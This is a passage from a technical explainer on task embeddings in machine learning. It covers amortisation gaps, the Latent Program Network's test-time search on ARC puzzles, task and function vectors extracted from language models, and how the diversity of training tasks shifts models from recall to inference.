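The second term is the approximation gap, which remains even after perfect optimisation, for instance because a single Gaussian cannot match a posterior with two peaks. In the slope family the posterior is Gaussian, so this term is zero. An encoder that returned a mean of 1 and the correct variance of 1/6 for the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ would have an amortisation gap of 1/3 of a nat (one nat is about 1.44 bits). On the task with slope 5, the posterior mean is 25/6, but the bounded encoder's mean can get no closer than 1, which leaves an amortisation gap of about 30 nats.

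Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, where $z$ describes a single image rather than a task. They optimised a separate distribution for each image and compared it with the encoder's. On handwritten digits, the amortisation gap was 1.34 nats and the approximation gap 1.43. On CIFAR photographs, which are harder to model, the gaps were 37.5 and 14.8. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on pictures of clothing. All of these were training images, so an encoder can be noticeably worse than optimisation even on data it has trained on, and there is little reason to expect a smaller gap on new tasks.

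Some of the gap can come from how an encoder combines its examples. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) analyses decoders that are linear in $z$ with a Gaussian prior, which include the slope family. For example, a context with inputs 1 and 1 has the same average input as one with inputs 0 and 2, but $\sum x^2$ is 2 in the first and 4 in the second, so the posterior variances are 1/3 and 1/5. An encoder that only averages $x$ must give both the same variance. Young shows that, in one dimension, the resulting part of the gap shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, and that also averaging products of features improves this to $1/n^2$. The analysis assumes that the encoder averages the same features the decoder uses. A network that learned to output $x^2$ for each example would avoid the problem.

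Optimisation closes the amortisation gap only if it has the right target. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) illustrate the gap with an encoder that gives a reasonable estimate in one pass and gradient ascent that then reaches the optimum. Their optimum takes the prior into account, whereas a search by likelihood alone in the slope family would move from a perfect encoder's estimate of 1.33, the posterior mean, to 1.6.

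### The Latent Program Network

Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, combined an encoder with test-time fitting in the Latent Program Network (LPN), which solves ARC and similar puzzles. For a new puzzle, LPN works as follows:

1. The encoder reads each demonstration pair separately and returns a normal distribution over $z$ for that pair.
2. LPN draws a vector from each distribution and averages them.
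3. Gradient ascent refines the average so that the decoder reproduces the demonstration outputs more accurately. LPN keeps the best vector it finds, which may not be the last.
4. The decoder takes this vector and the test input, and predicts the output grid.

The slope family shows why the average may need refining. Taken separately, the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ have posterior means of 1 and 1.2, so an encoder that got each pair right would give an average of 1.1. This is below 1.33, the posterior mean given both pairs, because averaging does not accumulate evidence and each estimate has been pulled towards zero as if its pair were the only one. A single search step with $\alpha=0.1$ takes 1.1 to 1.35, and further steps approach 1.6.

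Training imitates this procedure. To reconstruct the output of pair $i$, LPN encodes only the other $n-1$ pairs, averages their vectors, optionally refines the average with up to five gradient steps on those same pairs, and decodes the result with input $x_i$. If LPN also encoded pair $i$, say $(2,3)$, $z$ could contain the output 3, and the decoder could copy it without learning anything about slopes. When $z$ comes only from $(1,2)$, it has to contain something that also applies at $x=2$. The training loss includes a KL penalty that keeps each pair's distribution near a standard normal, as in PEARL.

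At test time, however, the search uses every demonstration, leaving none to check the result, so a flexible $z$ can overfit. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* that researchers often stop such searches early for this reason. In the slope family, stopping early can also substitute for the missing prior, because a search that starts at 0 passes 1.33 on its way to 1.6.

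### How much search adds

Macfarlane and Bonnet first used a simple puzzle family called Pattern. Each input is a black 10 by 10 grid with one blue cell, which marks where a 4 by 4 pattern appears in the output, and each task has its own pattern. The models trained on patterns with half their cells coloured, then were tested on patterns with more coloured cells. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for an LPN trained with one search step and for an in-context model, which reads all the demonstrations without forming a single task vector. It also gives results for test-time training, which updates the in-context model's weights on the new task, here for ten steps.

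| Coloured cells in the pattern | LPN, no search | LPN, 10 steps | LPN, 100 steps | In-context | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in training | 26.6 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| 75% | 7.4 | 93.1 | 97.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 59.9 | 88.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The last row is unusually clear evidence of inference failure. LPN solved none of the fully coloured patterns with the encoder's vector, but 88% with a better vector and the same decoder. The decoder could already draw most of these patterns, but the encoder had failed to find the vectors for them. However, Pattern is a narrow family in which every rule is "paste this" and only the picture changes.

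Accuracy also depends on the search method. In a related experiment on Pattern, drawing 250 vectors from the encoder's distribution and keeping the best gave 10.2% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for 100 gradient steps. Including search in training also helped LPN. A version trained without it reached 67.5% after 100 gradient steps, and results varied widely between runs. One search step in training seems to shape the space of vectors so that gradients lead to better vectors.

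The starting point also matters when the likelihood has more than one peak. In the slope family it has only one, so a search from anywhere ends at 1.6. A neural decoder's likelihood can have many, and gradient ascent climbs whichever one it starts on. Macfarlane and Bonnet found that starting from the encoder's guess worked much better than starting from the prior, however they had trained the model. A vector that gives the wrong answer can therefore still be a useful starting point if it is close to one that gives the right answer.

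Averaging also lets LPN accept any number of demonstrations. An in-context model trained on seven pairs per task scored 78% with seven pairs and 0% with one, three, 11, 15 or 19. An LPN trained the same way scored between 88% and 94% with each of these numbers of pairs after 100 search steps.

For ARC, Macfarlane and Bonnet trained a larger LPN, with 178 million parameters and a $z$ of 256 numbers, on examples from a program that generates new grids for the rules in ARC's public training set. They tested it on the original puzzles from that set, which have familiar rules but unseen grids, and on ARC's evaluation puzzles. The first column below gives the number of arithmetic operations per puzzle, and the others give the percentage of puzzles solved with two attempts. LPN uses no search at the lowest budget.

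| Operations | Familiar rules, LPN | Familiar rules, test-time training | Evaluation puzzles, LPN | Evaluation puzzles, test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{11}$ | 68.75 | 45.75 | 7.75 | 5.85 |
| $2\times10^{12}$ | 75.95 | 51.75 | 10.25 | 7.35 |
| $2\times10^{13}$ | 80.00 | 58.50 | 15.25 | 13.50 |
| $2\times10^{14}$ | 76.25 | 58.75 | 15.50 | 16.00 |
| $2\times10^{15}$ | 78.50 | 57.00 | 15.50 | 15.25 |

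Search doubled LPN's score on the evaluation puzzles from 7.75% to 15.50% (from 31 to 62 of the 400). LPN had failed at least those additional puzzles because it inferred a poor task vector. Search achieved nearly all of this gain with $2\times10^{13}$ operations, and using a hundred times more solved only one more puzzle. Test-time training briefly overtook LPN, but by only two puzzles.

The other 338 puzzles are harder to classify. The decoder may be unable to execute their rules, the search may have got stuck at a poor local optimum, or it may have found vectors that fit the demonstrations but fail on the test input. Checking whether the final vectors reproduced the demonstrations would distinguish the last explanation from the other two. Macfarlane and Bonnet suspect that LPN's training covered too narrow a range of rules. The architecture can evidently represent individual rules, because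 small versions of the decoder learned each of five ARC puzzles when trained on that puzzle alone.

### When the decoder is the limit

*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* suggests that fitting $z$ alone can find the best combination of operations a network already knows, but cannot add new operations. It offers this as one possible reason TRM scores higher than LPN on ARC, since TRM's weights also change when it trains on a new puzzle. TRM also uses more altered versions of each puzzle and a recursive network, so the comparison does not show which difference causes the higher score.

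Macfarlane and colleagues tested the limit more directly, with tasks that transform a sequence of 20 symbols. LPN solved all the tasks that were like those in training. But after training on shifts of one to five places, it solved only 3% of tasks with shifts of six to ten, even with search. After training on single operations, it solved 29% of tasks that required two operations in succession.

They then built the Neural Language Interpreter, which replaces the single vector with a sequence of learned instructions. Its decoder carries out the instructions one at a time, using the result of the previous one. With search, it solved 99% of the longer shifts and 91% of the combined operations, compared with 0% and 17% without search. The model had learned one instruction for shifting left by one place and another for shifting by two. Search expressed a shift of eight places as four of the first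 and two of the second, a longer sequence than any training task had needed.

LPN's search probably failed because no vector made its decoder perform the new tasks. The interpreter's decoder could perform them, but its encoder could not find the right instructions, so the interpreter succeeded only when search supplied them. The tasks suit this kind of decoder because a long shift is a series of short ones. On DeepCoder, a more varied benchmark of short list-processing programs, the interpreter did better on longer programs and new combinations, while LPN did better when the order of operations changed or a familiar operation had to work in a new way.

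### A single gradient step

Each search step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient. Hummos, del Río and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based inference of abstract task representations for generalization in neural networks*, studied how much one step can achieve. During training, their networks receive a label that identifies the task. At test time, the label is missing and the network's weights are frozen. The method starts with the same value for every label, takes one gradient step on these values to reduce the network's error, and converts the result into a probability for each label.

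In one experiment, the network reconstructed images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the label. A single gradient step identified the digit with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for a 50-step search and 91.9% for trying all ten labels. Hummos and colleagues also used the largest label value after the step to detect unfamiliar inputs. After training on digits, this value separated digits from pictures of clothing with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary classifier's confidence scored 0.73.

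For new tasks, they returned to searching over many steps. A network learned to predict streams of numbers with a mean of either 0.2 or 0.8, and then faced streams with other means. Outside the training range, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for a network trained without labels. The standard errors were 0.03 and 0.06, so this is only modest evidence of better extrapolation. In a language experiment, the labels identified three collections of text. Adjusting the label input reduced the network's loss on a fourth collection. On average, that loss was initially higher than that of a network without labels, since a network that relies on a task input does worse until it has a suitable one.

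### Searching with rewards

An agent can also fit $z$ to a new task, but its evidence is reward rather than correct outputs. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, began with models that had trained without any particular reward. Such a model computes a vector of features $\varphi(s)$ for each state $s$, and has a policy for every reward of the form $\varphi(s)^\top z$. Given a new reward function $r$, it finds $z$ by least squares over a set of states:

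$$z_r = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(s)\varphi(s)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(s)\,r(s)\big].$$

With one feature, $\varphi = x$, and $r = y$, the two examples from the slope family give 8/5, or 1.6, once again.

This formula finds the $z$ that best approximates the reward function, which may not be the $z$ whose policy earns the most reward. The features may miss part of the reward, and a network that learns a policy for every $z$ will not learn all of them perfectly. Sikchi and colleagues therefore continued the search in the environment, with the policy's weights frozen. In LoLA, one of their two methods, the agent tries several vectors near the current one from the same starting state, then shifts the current vector towards those that earned more reward than the others.

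Over 64 tasks, the search improved performance by 10–40% over the least-squares vector within a few tens of episodes. The frozen network already contained these better policies, so much of the original shortfall came from failing to infer the right vector. Runs that began at a random vector instead of $z_r$ started lower and took far longer to catch up, if they did at all. Fine-tuning the whole policy lowered performance at first, and a simulated humanoid lost its skills within a few steps. Searching only over $z$ limits the damage, because every candidate is a behaviour the network has already learned. But LoLA requires returning the environment to chosen states, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible for a physical robot.

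A fitted vector can also be stored. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) adjusts only the goal vector of a frozen Minecraft policy and keeps one vector for each task. Learning a new task cannot damage performance on earlier ones, because the shared weights never change.

*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar procedure to language models. It starts from the attention keys and values that a model computes when it reads a task's demonstrations, and refines them by gradient descent with the weights frozen. When training on one demonstration, the method hides the keys and values that came from it, for the same reason that LPN leaves out a pair. This was more accurate than having the model read the demonstrations without refinement, or than prompt tuning, which optimises vectors that start out unrelated to the demonstrations. It was about as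 accurate as test-time training and needed less computation. However, the result is much larger than an ordinary task embedding, because it includes keys and values for every demonstration token in every layer.

### Shared queries or an entry for each task

A model can have parameters for each task and an encoder as well. Gao, Schölkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Slots, Transitions, Loops*, compared such designs in June 2026 within one ARC model, Loop-OWM. Its task encoder has eight query vectors, which use attention to collect information from the demonstrations. The output conditions a network that updates the grid in four repeated steps. The researchers tried three sources for the queries:

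- Shared queries are the same for every task, so everything specific to a puzzle must come from its demonstrations.
- Per-task queries come from a table with a separate entry for each puzzle.
- The hybrid uses both kinds. Training can randomly drop the per-task queries so that the model does not depend on them entirely.

All three versions read the demonstrations. For a new puzzle, the per-task and hybrid versions need new entries, and all three continue training on the puzzle's demonstrations and variants of them. On ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, per-task entries did substantially better than shared queries alone, and the hybrid did slightly better than per-task entries. Gao and colleagues suggest that the entries give the model a place to store information about a particular puzzle's rule during this further training.

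That explanation is plausible, but the result applies to models that train on each new puzzle. Without that training, a new entry would contain no information about its puzzle, and shared queries might well do better. The hybrid's small lead comes from two runs and could be noise. The comparison also tests adding per-task capacity to an encoder, so it does not show that stored embeddings are better than encoded ones.

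HRM's developers told ARC Prize that stored embeddings did better than an encoder on ARC's small set of puzzles. This is still the closest thing to a direct comparison, and it hasn't been replicated. One possible reason for the result is that an encoder, unlike a stored embedding, has to learn a general mapping from demonstrations to rules, and each training task is just one example of that mapping. Generating more grids for the same 400 rules helps the encoder recognise those rules but adds no new ones. Without search, LPN scored 69% on familiar rules and 8% on the evaluation puzzles, which fits this explanation.

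The table compares the three routes, each used on its own. The exception for fitted vectors in the uncertainty row is the method of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, which updates a full posterior over a new task's weights.

| | Stored | Encoded | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a new task requires | a new row and further training, often of the network too | a context in the format the encoder trained on | examples with known outputs, or a chance to earn rewards |
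| Cost of a new task | high at first, then a simple lookup | one pass through the encoder | many passes through the network; most of LPN's gain on ARC took about 100 times the computation of a run without search |
| Data needs | can work with few training tasks, if each new task has enough examples to train its row | many varied training tasks | training tasks varied enough for the decoder to execute the new one |
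| Handling of uncertainty | a single vector with no measure of confidence | can output a variance, which may be inaccurate | usually a single vector, unless the method also tracks a posterior |
| Typical failure | no usable row for a new task, or a row that memorises details of its examples | the wrong vector for an unfamiliar task or context | a poor local peak, a vector that fits only the given examples, or no vector that the decoder can execute |

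## Task vectors inside language models

Stored, encoded and fitted embeddings are designed into a system. Language models seem to form something similar without being designed to. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can infer the task from the two examples and answer "Yellow". This ability is known as in-context learning. The model was originally trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text, not to summarise tasks.

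In principle, the model could answer without a summary. Attention lets the last position in the prompt read every example directly, so the network could compare "Corn" with "Apple" and "Lime" and base its answer on the closest match. In the slope family, it would predict $y$ at $x=3$ from the outputs of nearby examples without estimating the slope. To test whether a summary exists, researchers take an activation from one prompt and insert it into another.

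### Extraction and injection

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the following procedure:

1. Write a prompt with several examples of the task, ending in a dummy query such as "Plum →".
2. Run the model and record the activation at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model again on a prompt that contains only the real query, "Corn →". At layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's activation with the task vector.
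4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check the answer.

Because the vector comes from a prompt with a dummy query, it cannot contain the answer for "Corn". The second prompt has no examples, so the later layers can get information about the task only from the vector. In effect, the first $L$ layers serve as the encoder and the rest as the conditioned network. Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by trying different layers on separate data, and an intermediate layer worked best.

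"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" reports tests of seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. With the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without the vector or the examples, they reached only 10–20%.

The vector also tends to override examples of a different task. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and injected the vector for another. When the examples showed "give the next letter" and the vector was for "convert to upper case", the model converted the letter to upper case 77% of the time. When the examples put verbs in the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

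### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that carry this information. A transformer's attention layers consist of many separate heads, each of which moves information between positions. GPT-J, one of their models, has 448. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for a task $t$, which gave $\bar a^t$. They then shuffled the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task, replaced the head's output with $\bar a^t$, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

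$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across all tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on it. A task vector replaces the activation at the last token, whereas a function vector is a quantity to add to it.

On prompts without examples, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer with ten examples in the prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure from examples to other ways of specifying a task in the prompt, such as instructions.

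Todd and colleagues also tried to build vectors by arithmetic. To get a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list", they took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for naming the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. In GPT-J, the result was 60% accurate, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% when the model was given the examples instead. The same arithmetic was only 6% accurate when the task was to translate the last item into French, although the model reached 45% with examples. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) report that addition can also approximate the vectors for complex tasks in models that process images and text.

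### What one vector cannot express

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted blend of the examples in the prompt. They derive this for simplified transformers whose attention is linear. The task is to multiply an input vector $x$ by an unknown matrix $W$. With all the examples available, one attention layer can estimate $W$, up to scale, as

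$$W' = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top .$$

A task vector retains only a blended input $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and a blended output $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, with weights $\beta_i$. The resulting estimate, $\bar y\, \bar x^\top$, has rank one, so it maps every input to a multiple of $\bar y$.

Suppose the task is to swap $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the prompt shows one example in each direction. The sum over both examples gives

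$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which performs the swap. With equal weights, however, the blended input and the blended output are both $(1,1)$. The estimate becomes a matrix of ones, which turns either input into $(1,1)$, halfway between the two possible answers.

Whatever the weights, if a rank-one matrix sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both must be multiples of the same vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A single vector can therefore express only two kinds of swap, copying ($y = x$) and negation ($y = -x$).

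Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by mixing tasks with their inverses. For example, a prompt might contain "a → A, B → b, c → C", where the rule is to switch each letter's case. The table gives the proportion of correct answers.

| Task | One direction, ten examples | One direction, task vector | Both directions, ten examples | Both directions, task vector |
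|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The result is clearest for changing case, because the model made no errors when it had the examples. With the vector, it produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. Two tasks that are their own inverses were exceptions, as the theory predicts. Task vectors scored 0.98 on copying letters and 0.73 on antonyms, which are roughly a form of negation.

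But the algebra can't fully explain a real language model's behaviour. A rank-one matrix would also fail at ordinary conversion to upper case, because it would turn all 26 letters into multiples of one vector, yet the task vector scored 0.91 on that task. Another possibility is that the mixed prompt produces a blend of two task signals, "to upper" and "to lower", and the later layers can't select the right one. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* supports the idea of blending. It finds that each example contributes a small task signal and that the model's overall representation is roughly a weighted sum of these signals, with clear examples weighted more than ambiguous ones. PEARL's encoder combines transitions in much the same way.

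It is also unclear whether the failure is in inference or execution, because Dong and colleagues tested only vectors extracted from prompts and did not search for better ones.

If a task vector is equivalent to one example, several should work better than one. Dong and colleagues tested this by injecting a separate vector at every arrow in a prompt that also contained ordinary examples. With four examples, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with five. Part of the gain over no vectors comes from extra information, because each vector was extracted from another prompt with ten examples.

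A task vector can also help a model more than one ordinary example does. On the linguistic tasks, the same model scored 85% with a task vector alone and 56% with a single example. A later version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* accordingly describes task vectors as "representative demonstrations" distilled from the original demonstrations.

### Where the vector appears and how far it reaches

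PEARL computes a $z$ and keeps it for a whole episode. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report that a language model's task vector is much shorter-lived. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and prompts that put a letter and a colon before each question and answer. They extracted activations from these formatting tokens as well as from the final colon, and moved each one to the matching position in a prompt without examples.

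The colon just before an answer gave a usable task vector. The other formatting tokens restored almost no accuracy in most tasks, even after many examples, yet a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt showed from nearly any of them. Information about the task is therefore present throughout the prompt, but moving it mostly doesn't make the model perform the task, which is another reason to be cautious about cluster plots. However, activations from the colon that introduces a question partly restored the task when Li and colleagues moved them to the colon before the answer.

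For 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors extracted after more examples worked better, so the vector accumulates evidence. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved at both as the number of examples grew, but even after 32 examples the vector recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Counting may need intermediate results that a single activation doesn't carry. Overwriting an activation in a middle layer might also erase results that earlier layers computed, although function vectors, which don't overwrite activations, didn't work well on these tasks either.

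Task vectors also had limits on longer answers. When the task was to give antonyms for three words, or to apply a different rule to each word, the vector's effect often faded after the first output. It faded most when the rules differed, and in that case the vector covered only the first rule. Vectors for the later rules formed at the commas before the later answers, but injecting those alone did not fully restore performance. On some tasks that treat a list as a whole, however, one vector supported the entire answer.

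Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, using a much larger collection of 3,096 tasks with 30 examples each. They found that in Llama-3-8B, task vectors worked best around the 15th layer, their success varied greatly by type of task, and complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

### New sentences and new tasks

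Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested both kinds of vector on sentences whose combinations of words did not appear in the examples. The tasks were to find the negating word in a sentence and to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto extracted the vectors from prompts with ten examples and injected them into GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, a more recent model.

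The vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B at finding the negating word. Their accuracy at finding the scope of the negation was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format. Their effect may have faded during answers that required several words, but they also did poorly when the answer was only the last word of the scope, which suggests that length was not the only problem.

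As in the work of Todd and colleagues, these percentages cover only sentences that the model got right with ten examples. GPT-J found the negating word in 62% of all the test sentences, so a vector that works on 90% of those sentences works on about 56% of the full test set. A simple baseline scored 64.7% on this task, slightly more than either model did with examples, so even the successful vectors may represent a shallow rule.

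More importantly, the researchers tested each vector on new sentences, but only for the task whose examples had produced it. Success on these tests suggests that the vector represents the task rather than details of the examples, but not that the model could find or use a suitable vector for an unfamiliar task.

The selection of tasks adds to the problem, because an experimenter can extract a useful vector only from a prompt that already makes the model perform the task. Tasks the model can't do therefore tend to be dropped before the test. Yanaka and Yamamoto left out one format for marking scope, a list of zeros and ones, because both models scored 0% on it even with examples. The remaining tasks, such as antonyms and translation, are common in language models' training text. The vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list is a partial exception because Todd and colleagues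 built it without examples of the combined task, but no one withheld that combination from GPT-J's training.

### Forcing the model through a task vector

Researchers need to control the training tasks to test new ones properly, so they train small transformers from scratch. They can also use these models to compare the geometry of trained and novel tasks, which depends on how varied the training tasks are. Finally, they can test whether a network generalises better when it has to form a task vector.

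Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) expected that learning the right latent variables would improve in-context learning. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, they compared two designs with the same number of parameters. The plain transformer had eight layers, and the query could attend to every example. In the bottleneck model, a four-layer transformer compressed the examples into a fixed-size vector. A second network received only this vector and the query, so it could not compare the query with individual examples.

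The comparison covered regression, classification and three reasoning problems. For regression and classification, the researchers drew test queries from a distribution three times as wide as in training. The hidden parameters still came from the training distribution, so this tested unusual inputs rather than unusual tasks. The reasoning problems did test new tasks, made by recombining parts of the training tasks. In Alchemy, one of these problems, each task specifies how potions transform stones, and the researchers held out 100,000 of the 167,424 possible rule combinations for testing. The other two were solving visual pattern puzzles and predicting gene activity after a new pair of genes had been switched off.

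The bottleneck gave no significant advantage on any of these tests. Both designs did well on the training distribution and generalised fairly well on classification and the recombined tasks. Both failed on the distant regression queries, where the plain transformer was slightly better.

The bottleneck model identified the task on most problems, since a linear readout could recover the true hidden parameters from its vector. Training the vector to make them even easier to recover brought almost no benefit. Mittal and colleagues then replaced the second network with the correct formula, which for linear regression multiplies the inferred weights by the query. Performance on the harder tests improved greatly, and the model effectively solved most of the tasks. In the slope family, the ordinary bottleneck model would be like one that correctly infers $z=1.33$ but has learned to multiply accurately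 only for small $x$.

This resembles an execution failure, although that term has so far been defined for new tasks, and the regression tests used new inputs. The correct formula did not help with nonlinear regression, where the hidden variable was all the weights of a small neural network. Mittal and colleagues suspect that those weights were too hard to infer from the examples. The bottleneck clearly made the model easier to interpret. In Alchemy, editing the vector to specify a different rule changed the model's predictions to match, but the same method did not work on the plain transformer.

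Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, obtained a more favourable result with a milder constraint. They first found that small transformers sometimes form task vectors without encouragement. On linear regression with six inputs, injecting the vector into a three-layer model gave a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. In deeper models, the information spread over several layers, and with eight layers a single vector was almost useless. They therefore added a second term to the training loss:

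$$\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}};\tau_i),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big).$$

The first term is the usual error when the model $M$ is given a prompt $P_i$ with $i$ examples of the task $f$. The second is its error on a separate query without examples, after the activation $\tau_i$ from a chosen layer is injected. With this loss, the vector worked nearly as well as the full set of examples, provided the chosen layer was in the middle or later part of the network.

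Yang and colleagues then tested the models on prompts unlike those in training. For instance, they trained models on $\sin(w^\top x)$ and tested them on $\sqrt{w^\top x}$. In another test, they changed the rule partway through the prompt. The models with the extra loss did as well as ordinary ones or better. Their advantage was large when the rule changed but only slight when linear regression became quadratic.

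These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Mittal and colleagues. The extra loss encourages the model to form a task vector but leaves the examples accessible, so the model can still use them when the vector isn't enough. The tests also differed, since coping with a change of rule is mainly a matter of inferring which examples are outdated and ignoring them, whereas the distant regression queries required a more accurate prediction function. The benefit also depended on which layer held the vector, and someone facing a truly unfamiliar task would have to choose that layer in advance.

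Separating inference from prediction may be most useful when the context is ambiguous. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, trained transformers on sequences from about 12,000 related generators. Early in a sequence, when many generators were still plausible, the transformers' predictions were noticeably worse than the exact Bayesian ones. The researchers then trained a second network to propose possible task vectors $z_1,\dots,z_S$ from the sequence so far, and averaged the predictions:

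$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \approx \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(x_t\mid x_{<t},z_s).$$

With five samples, a transformer with 1.1 million parameters made predictions about as close to the Bayesian ones as a plain transformer with 6.3 million did. This comparison leaves out the parameters of the second network, which Gagnon and colleagues deliberately made larger than necessary. The advantage shrank as the transformers grew, and at the largest size the plain version was better however many samples they drew.

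## How the variety of training tasks decides between recall and inference

A network trained on only a few tasks can do well on them by memorising each one and picking whichever best fits the examples it is given. This strategy, called recall, fails on new tasks. Inference means working out the task from the examples, even if it is not one the network has memorised.

Suppose the slope family's training tasks had only slopes 0 and 1, equally often. For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, slope 0 leaves errors of 2 and 3, while slope 1 leaves errors of 1 and 1. With noise of variance 1, the log of the likelihood ratio is

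$$\frac{(2^2+3^2)-(1^2+1^2)}{2}=5.5,$$

so the examples favour slope 1 by $e^{5.5}$, or about 245 to 1. The posterior mean is 0.996, compared with 1.33 under the normal prior.

More examples can make recall less accurate. Before any examples, the model estimates the slope as 0.5, the average of the two trained slopes, 0 and 1. If the true slope is 0.6, noiseless examples favour slope 1 over slope 0 by a factor of $e^{0.1\sum x^2}$. When $\sum x^2$ reaches 50, this factor is about 148 and the estimate is 0.993. The error has grown from 0.1 to about 0.4, although the model has become more certain.

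But no estimator has a lower average error on the two training tasks than one that recalls them. Training therefore favours recall, so it is surprising that networks ever learn anything else.

### Counting the training tasks

Researchers have mostly studied this question with linear regression, in which the input is a vector $x$ and a hidden weight vector $w$ replaces the slope. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that a transformer trained on 10,000 weight vectors in 20 dimensions had an error of about 0.001 on new weight vectors after 40 examples. Using the best of the 10,000 training vectors would have given an error of about 0.5.

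Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks, $M$. They drew $M$ weight vectors from a normal distribution in eight dimensions and trained a transformer only on those tasks, with up to 16 examples per prompt and noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. They then tested it on new vectors from the same distribution and compared its predictions with two formulas. The recall formula weights each training vector by how well it fits the examples:

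$$\hat w_{\text{recall}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

This is the two-slope calculation with a longer list. The inference formula is ridge regression, which uses the whole normal distribution as its prior:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

In one dimension with $\sigma^2=1$, it gives the familiar 8/6.

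With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recall formula and did badly on new tasks. With more, it moved towards ridge regression, and at 32,768 tasks it was as accurate as ridge regression, even on tasks halfway between two training tasks. The recall formula also approaches ridge regression as the number of training tasks grows, but much more slowly. The transformer also outperformed a version of recall that blurred each remembered vector by the best possible amount, so imprecise memory does not explain the difference either.

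Raventós and colleagues report that the effect of further training reverses somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With fewer tasks, more examples of each task made the transformer rely more on recall. With more tasks, the extra examples made it behave more like ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training error.

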